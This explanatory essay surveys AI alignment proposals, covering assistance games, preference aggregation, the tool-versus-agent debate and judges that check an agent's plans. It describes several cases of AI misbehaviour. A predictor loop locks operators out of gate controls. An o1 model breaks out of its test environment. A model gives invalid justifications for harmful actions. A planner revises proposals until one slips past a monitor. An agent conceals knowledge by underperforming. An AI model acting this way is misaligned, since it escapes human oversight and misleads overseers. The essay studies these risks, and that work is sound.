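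Suppose the assistant at the reservoir assigns a 60% probability to the operator wanting to keep the lake full for the summer and 40% to her wanting to make room for a storm. Helping with the right goal earns 10 points and working towards the wrong one loses 10. If the assistant acts on the likelier goal, its expected score is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. Asking her first takes off 1 point but reveals the right goal, which raises the expected score to 9, so the assistant asks. Training on ratings of single replies, by contrast, tends to discourage clarifying questions.

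The assistant also has a reason to let the operator overrule it, because her attempt to do so is evidence about her goal. It gains nothing by deceiving her, since its reward depends on what she wants, not on what she says about the result.

All this depends on the assistant's confidence. In the example, it stops asking once it is more than 95% sure of the goal. If a poor model of the person has made it 97% sure of the wrong goal, it will go ahead without asking and may dismiss her objections as mistakes.

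### A building assistant in Minecraft

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10<sup>400</sup>. A player tries to copy a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. They gain a point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and lose a point for each mistake.

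An assistant trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error, learned to build almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Even the best version built only 7% of the house. In AssistanceZero, one part of the network predicts which block belongs in each place, and another predicts the player's next action. A tree search like AlphaZero's uses both predictions to choose the assistant's actions. With the same simulated player, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house.

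The choice of simulated player also mattered. Models that assumed people play as well as possible built far faster than people do. Models that only imitated recordings of people predicted single actions well but fell behind over a whole house, because small errors added up. Combining imitation with planning worked best. After ten minutes of building alone, this player had finished 75% of a house, compared with 80% for real people.

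The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like current AI products. One predicted the player's next action, much as a code-completion tool does. They trained the other further to imitate an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Actions the simulated player needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts the player | 2% | 240 |
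| Imitates an expert assistant | 3% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Players were impressed that it learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

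The study doesn't show that assistance games are better than learning from ratings, because Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train an assistant from ratings. They thought raters would struggle to judge single moves, such as a step to the left. Minecraft also makes it easy to define goals and measure success, which is the hardest part elsewhere. The researchers had a large collection of houses to draw goals from, and during training they could score every block against the blueprint. No such blueprint exists for what a town's residents want. For chatbots, they suggest using written task descriptions as goals and a language model to judge success, but the assistant could then gain by deceiving the judge.

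### Do people have preferences to find?

Every Minecraft player had one complete goal that never changed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that real preferences are seldom this complete or stable, so a general AI system should not aim to satisfy them, however well it infers them.

Preferences can be incomplete. For example, someone may be unable to rank staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty against moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This differs from rating the two equally, because a small bonus for moving would break a tie but probably wouldn't settle this choice. No score can represent this, because if two options have equal scores, any improvement to one puts it ahead.

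According to a traditional argument, such a person is irrational because others can exploit them. The person might trade security with the bonus for democracy, then trade democracy for security without the bonus, and end up worse off than when they started. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option they have already turned down.

Preferences also change. People get used to what is available, learn more, or take up an art form in order to come to appreciate it. A system could aim for what they would want if they were better informed, but that doesn't help when their preferences change for other reasons. A system that serves only present wishes may also change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that people form preferences partly through their dealings with AI, so high satisfaction could mean that a system respects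 their wishes or that it has shaped them.

Finally, a preference is a ranking without the reasons behind it. The town may prefer plan C because it fears floods or because it doesn't trust the gates, and the two reasons would lead to different choices once someone replaced the gates.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade price against quality. They argue that a general assistant should follow standards that suit its role, as a doctor or a lawyer does, and that everyone with a stake in that role should help negotiate them. The assistant should also have no preference about which tasks people give it, because an assistant that earns points on every task would otherwise have a reason to talk its user into setting easier ones. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this indifference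 into a large system.

The criticisms are more convincing than the proposed replacement. A planner can't search for plans that fit "the role of a good assistant" without a way to judge whether a plan fits. In practice, a language model would probably do this by comparing each plan with a written standard, which brings back the problems of ordinary language.

### How little a limit requires

People can agree that nobody should drown even if they disagree about what a trout is worth or have no view on it. This is the best defense of designs built around safety against the argument made by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, and davidad's hope that a short list of requirements could be enough depends on it.

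Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, show how little a system would have to ask. Each person has a minimum standard and only says "yes" or "no" to proposals. A proposal can be a mixture, such as sending 90% of requests to a capable AI model and 10% to a safer one. In one of their examples, three people value three options like this:

| Person | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Mixture of 25%, 60% and 15% |
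|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Cas | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

No single option is acceptable to all three people, but the mixture is. The method either finds such a mixture or proves that none exists, in which case people need better options. It doesn't use the numbers in the table, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether Ann's 0.6 means as much as Ben's.

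The method still assumes that everyone has stable values and judges a mixture of options by its average value. Someone who would refuse an option outright might also refuse a 15% chance of it, especially if the town can only choose once. And since everyone has a veto, the system has to ask every person.

Limits therefore avoid much, but not all, of the criticism. People's views of what counts as harm can change, and a town that has always flooded may set its limit too high. If people prefer some of the plans that meet the limits to others, they also need some kind of score.

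### Combining the wishes of two towns

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI system as a voting rule, with the people it affects as voters and its possible outputs as candidates. Many current systems don't collect votes. A system that did would need a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule can determine which output wins.

Suppose two towns share a river and can afford one project:

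| Project | Worth to town one | Worth to town two | Sum | Product | Product if town one claims a fallback worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 10 | 2 | **12** | 20 | **12** |
| Pipeline | 5 | 5 | 10 | **25** | 5 |
| Wells | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 | 6 |

The dam has the highest sum, although town two gets little from it. The economist John Nash proposed multiplying the gains instead, which favours the pipeline because a small gain for either town makes the product small. The ranking by product also doesn't depend on the units each town uses. If town two multiplied all its figures by ten, the pipeline would have the highest sum, but the order of the products would stay the same.

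Nash's rule counts only what each side gains over its *fallback*, which is what it would get if the talks failed. The fourth and fifth columns assume that both fallbacks are worth nothing. If town one falsely claims that it could build something worth 4 by itself, its gains shrink to 6, 1 and 2. The products become 12, 5 and 6, and town one gets its dam. So Nash's rule protects the weaker side only if someone can check what each side would do without an agreement.

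### The roadmap of 2023

In 2023, Turan, Collins and colleagues published a roadmap for the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit that wanted to build a small version of davidad's Open Agency Architecture for everyday decisions such as dividing a public budget. People would describe a decision in ordinary language, and a language model would turn the description into a formal list of options. At first, a group of experts, rather than a world model, would predict what each option would lead to.

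The system would then ask participants which features of the decision they cared about and suggest a measure for each. For fairness, it might suggest the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Participants would assign each feature a weight, and the system would combine their scores with Nash's rule. Suggested measures are convenient, but they can fail to capture what participants care about. By the Gini coefficient, for example, a project worth 1 to each town is just as fair as the pipeline, and fairer than the wells.

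The roadmap addresses false fallbacks. In the code that davidad had written for two participants, the fallback is a "Random Dictator", which gives each side an even chance of choosing alone, so neither town can invent a better fallback. Town one would choose the dam and town two the pipeline, so the fallback is worth 7.5 to town one and 3.5 to town two on average. No project in the table, and no lottery among them, improves on those figures for both towns, so they may as well use the fallback. A project worth 8 to town one and 4 to town two would be better for both. The towns could still lie about how much each project is worth to them.

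The institute doesn't appear to have released the complete prototype described in the roadmap. A later collection of proposals, the *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, still lists methods for combining preferences as work to be done. The idea of automated bargaining reappeared in ARIA's programme, which davidad later designed.

### ARIA's search for a fair veto

In October 2024, ARIA offered £3.4 million for up to 18 months of research on how society could govern its gatekeepers. It asked for bargaining methods, ways to deliberate about acceptable risk, and "societal risk curves", which nuclear regulators already use to set a lower acceptable frequency for accidents that kill more people. For example, a town might accept a flood that kills one person once every thousand years, but accept a flood that kills a hundred people only once every million years. ARIA funded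 six teams, including one working on combining safety preferences and one on writing specifications through public deliberation.

Setting limits raises the question of whose objections should count. A simple majority could approve a plan that ruins a minority, while a veto for everyone could block every plan. The team working on combining preferences has produced a detailed answer. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) look for the options a society should consent to, and leave the final choice among them for later.

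One of their rules gives a group a veto in proportion to its size. A group of $k$ people out of $n$ can block an option if none of them finds it acceptable and

$$\text{share of options they all prefer to it} > 1 - \frac{k}{n}$$

Suppose 25 of a town's 100 residents live on low ground and rank ten release plans the same way. Because they make up 25% of the town, they can block any plan if they prefer more than 75% of the plans to it. They prefer 90% of the plans to their last choice and 80% to their second-to-last, so they can block both. They can't block their third-to-last choice, because they prefer only 70% of the plans to it.

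This rule can still let through a plan that hardly anyone accepts if the people who reject it disagree about what would be better. Dong and colleagues therefore prefer a version that replaces $n$ with the number of people who find the option acceptable. If the other 75 residents accept a plan, the right-hand side falls to about 67%, and the 25 can block a third plan. An option that more people reject than accept always fails.

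The rules were tested on five datasets, one of which contains people's opinions of AI answers to 319 ethical questions. In 50 cases, majority approval let through an answer that a minority should have been able to block. The simpler veto rule let through an answer that most people found unacceptable in 52 cases, while the combined rule avoided both errors. All these results assume that people answer truthfully, and the example of the two towns shows why they might not.

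ARIA had planned to spend a further £1 million, from about late 2026, on studying how its systems affect society. Ammann's thesis still lists how to combine people's preferences as an open problem, but ARIA's open call in December 2026 is for cybersecurity.

### Letting an AI agent speak for you

Few people have time to discuss every specification. Anthis and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, tested whether AI agents could do it for them. Each of 746 people in the United States helped divide a budget for AI safety using three different methods. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents that played invented people. In another, an agent interviewed them and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

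On average, people rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they took part themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 with the single model. They considered the two kinds of discussion about equally fair and were evenly split on which they would prefer. These results don't show how agents compare with ordinary public debate, because nobody deliberated with another person.

Taking part also changed what people wanted. On average, they moved 15.4% of their own preferred budget to other priorities after a direct discussion, and 13.9% after an agent spoke for them. This fits the view that people partly form their preferences while stating them. A planner given the budgets from before the discussion would have used preferences that many people no longer held an hour later.

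In 5,947 further discussions with simulated people, the researchers varied the agents' instructions. Agents had more influence on the final budget when told to write longer messages, cooperate less or demand specific amounts. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence. Someone who learned this could gain influence by rewording their agent's prompt. About 80% of the participants said they were moderately or extremely worried about such manipulation.

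## Whether dividing the work removes the danger

Better predictions and better ways of stating preferences make a planner more useful, but they don't settle whether it is safe to build a very capable one. Critics of every proposal described so far have objected that a planner strong enough to be worth having is dangerous wherever it sits in the system. The main arguments on both sides go back to a 2012 debate about whether advanced AI could work like Google Maps.

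### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished *tools* from *agents* in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of the organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. An agent makes the same calculation but carries out the best action instead of displaying it. Programmers can usually separate calculating the best action from carrying it out, so Karnofsky thought they could leave out the second step even in a very advanced system.

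The Singularity Institute hoped to give an agent a goal that it could safely pursue by itself. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 experts had checked the case for that goal, arguing that complex plans usually fail when nobody can correct them along the way. With a tool, people can examine each plan and its predicted results before they act. Some critics pointed out that a tool might have to act to gather the data it needs to score its options. Karnofsky replied that it could work with the data it had, recommend collecting more and explain why.

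Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He counted four components in Karnofsky's sketch whose workings nobody had specified: something that understands what the user wants, a world model, a planner, and something that explains the plan to the user. Yudkowsky pointed out that if the planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people can't confirm for themselves that the protein will fold into the right shape. AlphaFold can now predict the shape, but people who rely on it are trusting a second AI system.

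If designers required plans that people understand, the planner would also be optimizing what people believe. In an example Yudkowsky adapts from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system answers that he will soon die of it, with 99.999% certainty. He then kills himself, which satisfies the request because the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing. If plans are scored on good outcomes instead of accurate explanations, a false report might do even better.

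These examples assume a system that chooses its words for their effect. Karnofsky's tool only has to find the best action and describe it by a fixed procedure, the way Google Maps draws a route on a map. This is a good defence for a route, but a plan with ten thousand steps needs a summary, and something has to decide what to leave out. In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, Yudkowsky denied that a tool would be much easier to design correctly, though he didn't completely deny that it might be safer.

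### The cost of waiting for people

Even if tools are safer, people may not keep using them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents will outperform tools both economically and at learning.

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it becomes faster. If people's approval takes a share $h$ of the total time and the AI's part becomes $k$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

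$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

When human approval takes half the total time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. Suppose an AI system writes a change to a program in 10 minutes and an engineer reviews it in 30. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the job takes 31 minutes instead of 40, while a competitor that uses the same AI and skips the review needs one minute.

The disadvantage of delay depends on how soon a decision must be made. A town that sets its reservoir releases once a day loses almost nothing by meeting for an hour first, but a trading firm that waited an hour before each trade could not stay in business.

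People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which each player uses a chess program. At first, people played better than the programs alone by choosing among the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a wrong click. Gwern expects people who supervise AI to lose the skills they need to check it, until their approval is a formality.

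Karnofsky considered that people might build agents to get ahead of rivals. He argued that anyone reckless enough to do this would also ignore safety theory, so the remedy was to prevent them from launching unsafe agents. Stopping them requires enforceable rules, and davidad no longer expects the international agreement that his plan relied on.

Gwern's second argument is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to do. Suppose engineers know that a dike starts to leak somewhere within a 10-metre range of water levels, and they want to find that level to the nearest centimetre. A system that only receives measurements at random levels would need roughly a thousand. One that can set the level itself can halve the range with each test, so it needs about ten, though some of those tests would make the dike leak.

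One of Gwern's examples is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which reached professional level by learning to predict people's moves and surpassed every human player by playing against itself. Gwern adds that experts avoid the worst mistakes, so recordings of experts contain few such mistakes. A tool trained on these recordings may take no actions itself but still give terrible advice in an unusual situation.

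The economic argument has held up well. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) observes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that people increasingly use models for long tasks without human supervision. Companies build agents because their customers want them, according to *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. One answer to the forum question *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* called both sides "fairly wrong", because AI had become very general while remaining "extremely non-agentic". That description fit the early chatbots but is now out of date.

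The argument about learning has held up less clearly. Language models get most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text, which involves no choice of actions. Developers then train them further by trial and error, which has made them much better at long tasks. So models can gain a great deal of intelligence without agency, but the most useful systems have both. The same web page warns that training for effectiveness makes models more "driven", and mentions that OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

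This shows that people won't keep AI as a tool just because tools are safer, though it doesn't show that Karnofsky was wrong about safety. A proposal that has a person review each plan before it is carried out will work only for tasks where delay does little harm, or under rules that also apply to competitors.

### Too weak to matter, or too strong to trust

Soares applied the objection to divided systems in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He addresses an imaginary version of Drexler and warns that he may be misrepresenting the real Drexler. He expects splitting AI into separate services to have one of two results. Either none of the parts has the kind of intelligence that matters, and the system can't do anything important, or one part has enough of it to contain "a whole alignment problem (hard parts and all)". He also expects undivided systems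 to become dangerous before people with a set of limited services can do anything about it.

The first possibility now seems less relevant than the second, since designers can put a general model in every role. Drexler and davidad both accept that some parts will be very capable. Drexler relies on the other parts to keep them in check, under conditions that make collusion fail. In davidad's Open Agency Architecture, the planner is the part with "enough AGI", and a formal specification and a model checker are supposed to keep it on target. He concedes that this avoids the central problem, if that problem is to build a system humanity could happily defer to forever. He sees his design as a compromise for a time when AI is advancing quickly and the theory isn't ready.

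A commenter replied that the central problem is the more modest one of building a system that gains understanding people don't already have, in whatever fields an impressive task requires, without killing people. In davidad's proposal, AI systems seemed to gain this understanding in the first step, while helping to write the world model and before there is anything to check a plan against.

He answered that this step would add little new science. He thinks engineering, which he leaves to the planner, is what produces large effects on the world and requires superhuman ingenuity. He expected an AI system to find few unknown physical effects just by thinking harder about existing data, because the data usually don't settle such questions.

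Soares and davidad disagree about whether the search itself has to produce new understanding of the world. In davidad's design, people have read everything the model contains about the world before the search begins. The search may produce a surprising plan, but only one based on facts people have already read. Soares expects much of an advanced system's ability to come from outside its training, just as most human knowledge accumulated in culture instead of genes. If useful plans depend on what a system discovers during the search, a search limited to known facts will miss them, and a search without that limit will use knowledge nobody has checked.

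The history of Rubik's Cube gives each side some support. Yudkowsky recounts that mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. They knew the rules throughout, so they needed no new facts about the world, which fits davidad's picture of engineering. But they had to invent new mathematics, and Yudkowsky concludes that a planner able to match them must be capable of original research. Such a planner is very powerful even if it has no information that people lack.

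Many other tasks need new facts, such as whether a new drug is toxic, so davidad's position is stronger for software than for medicine. Bengio's design leaves experiments to people, but if Gwern is right about learning, a system that runs its own experiments will make discoveries faster.

### A predictor in a loop

Separating prediction from planning also fails to help if somebody can easily put them back together. A few lines of code are enough. The program describes the present situation $s_t$ to the predictor, asks how likely an outcome $X$ is after each available action, takes the best action, and starts again:

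$$a_t = \arg\max_a \; P(X \mid s_t, a)$$

This is a simple version of the planning loop, with the predictor as its world model. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's essay said he routinely does something similar. He writes a program that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible.

Such a loop can seek power even if no part of it has a goal. Suppose the town's program chooses the action most likely, according to the predictor, to leave the lake full on 1 May. The predictor gives 90% for holding water back, because the operators might still release some before a storm. If the program can also lock the operators out of the gate controls, the predictor correctly gives 97% for doing both, so the program locks them out. Bengio's safeguards against goals that arise in the predictor during training wouldn't prevent this, because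 the predictor is working correctly. His guardrail might, if it counted the lockout as harm.

The question also doesn't specify who will choose the later actions. If the predictor assumes that people will take over tomorrow, it evaluates only today's release. If it assumes that the program will keep running, actions that protect the program from interruption will tend to score higher. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of the passage about tools, raised a related problem. The predictor might calculate what happens if people carry out an action or what happens if the program recommends it, and the results can differ.

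People might even build the agent because the tool recommends it. *Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical tool that looks for the best plan its owners can carry out with their resources. The AI is one of those resources and may be better at the job than anything else they have, so the best plan may be to let it act.

In the discussion *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, one participant replied that this is hardly an argument against research on tools, because people could also use the methods behind a safe agent to build an unsafe one. That is true, but it means a predictor's safety depends on who can query it and what they do with its predictions. Designers can help by restricting the list of actions. For example, a program that can only set a reservoir's daily release to a value between two limits can't lock anyone out. But nobody can write such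 a list for a task like "run the company".

### What a capable agent has to know

One might hope to keep a planner safe by keeping it ignorant, with all knowledge of the world in a separate part that people control. The theorem in *General agents contain world models*, by four researchers at Google DeepMind, puts a limit on that hope. It concerns agents that can pursue many different goals, each made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals to complete in order. Suppose that for every such goal the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Then anyone with access to its policy can work out the probability $P$ of each transition in its environment, with an error of at most

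$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The table shows this limit for an agent that is at least 90% as successful as the best possible one ($\delta = 0.1$).

| Sub-goals the agent can handle | Largest error if the true probability is 5% | Largest error if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.8 points | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 3.3 points | 0.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0 points | 0.15 points |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 0.05 points |

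The town chose the wrong plan if its model understated a 5% flood risk by more than one percentage point. If the whole winter counts as a single transition, the theorem guarantees enough accuracy to rule out such an error only for an agent that can handle goals with about a thousand sub-goals. For a rarer event with a 0.1% risk, the possible error at a thousand sub-goals is larger than the risk itself, so an agent this capable could still treat the event as impossible.

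The procedure extracts a probability by giving the agent a choice between two mutually exclusive goals and observing which one it pursues. For example, the agent's first action might commit it to betting either that a gate will jam at most $k$ times in 100 openings or that it will jam more than $k$ times. If the gate jams 5% of the time, a competent agent picks "more than $k$" when $k$ is 4 and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 5. The value of $k$ at which the agent's choice switches reveals the 5% rate. The procedure needs only the agent's choices, so it also works on a system whose internal calculations are secret.

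The researchers tested a simplified version of the extraction method on an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The extracted model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem holds regardless of how developers built or trained the agent, but only in a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, where the agent sees everything and can get from any state to any other. The last condition excludes irreversible events, such as deaths in a flood. The condition that the agent sees everything excludes the SmartVault, where the difficulty is that the cameras don't show whether the diamond is real. The extraction also relies on the agent performing well on the test goals, so an agent that deliberately chose badly could conceal what it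 had learned.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. The researchers prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. The proof also requires success at a range of goals, so a planner for one narrow task may not need a general model. But any planner that can achieve the many different goals people might give it must contain roughly the knowledge that designers hoped to keep in the separate world model.

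The proof that an agent must contain a world model doesn't imply that a world model must contain an agent, so the theorem is no objection to Scientist AI. It also doesn't show that an agent uses its model when it acts, or that it stores its goals and knowledge separately. The researchers see extraction as a way to obtain models for checking plans in fields where AI has learned more than people can write down. That would be valuable, but nobody has shown that the procedure works on anything nearly as complex as a town. As with any other predictor, a weakness of an extracted model is that anyone could combine it with a search and a new goal.

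### Whether a separate judge would help

A system can know what an action will lead to and still not act on that knowledge. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found that a model often took an action even though, when asked directly, it said the action would harm real people.

This is some evidence for a separate judge. The model could often recognize the harm, so a second copy whose only task was to assess the action, and which could block it, would probably have prevented many of these cases. Vaid's successful reviewer was also a copy of the model it checked. An automatic judge answers in seconds, so it also avoids most of the delay that Gwern describes. The engineer could then do the 30-minute review only when the judge is unsure.

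The judge needs a source of facts independent of the agent. Järviniemi and colleagues report that the model gave invalid justifications for its actions, and warn that this could make monitoring harder. A judge that reads the agent's account of the situation might accept the same justifications. It would be safer to give the judge an independent record of the action and its likely targets.

The finding is weaker evidence about a powerful planner. When the researchers asked their question, nothing was searching for a plan that would get the wrong answer from the model. Suppose a judge misses 1% of harmful plans, and the planner revises its proposal after every rejection. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 harmful proposals gets through is

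$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

A planner that learns from rejections would need fewer attempts to get a plan past the judge. Designers can lower the risk by having the system stop the task and call a person after the first few rejections. This brings back some of the delay, but only for tasks in which the judge has already rejected plans.
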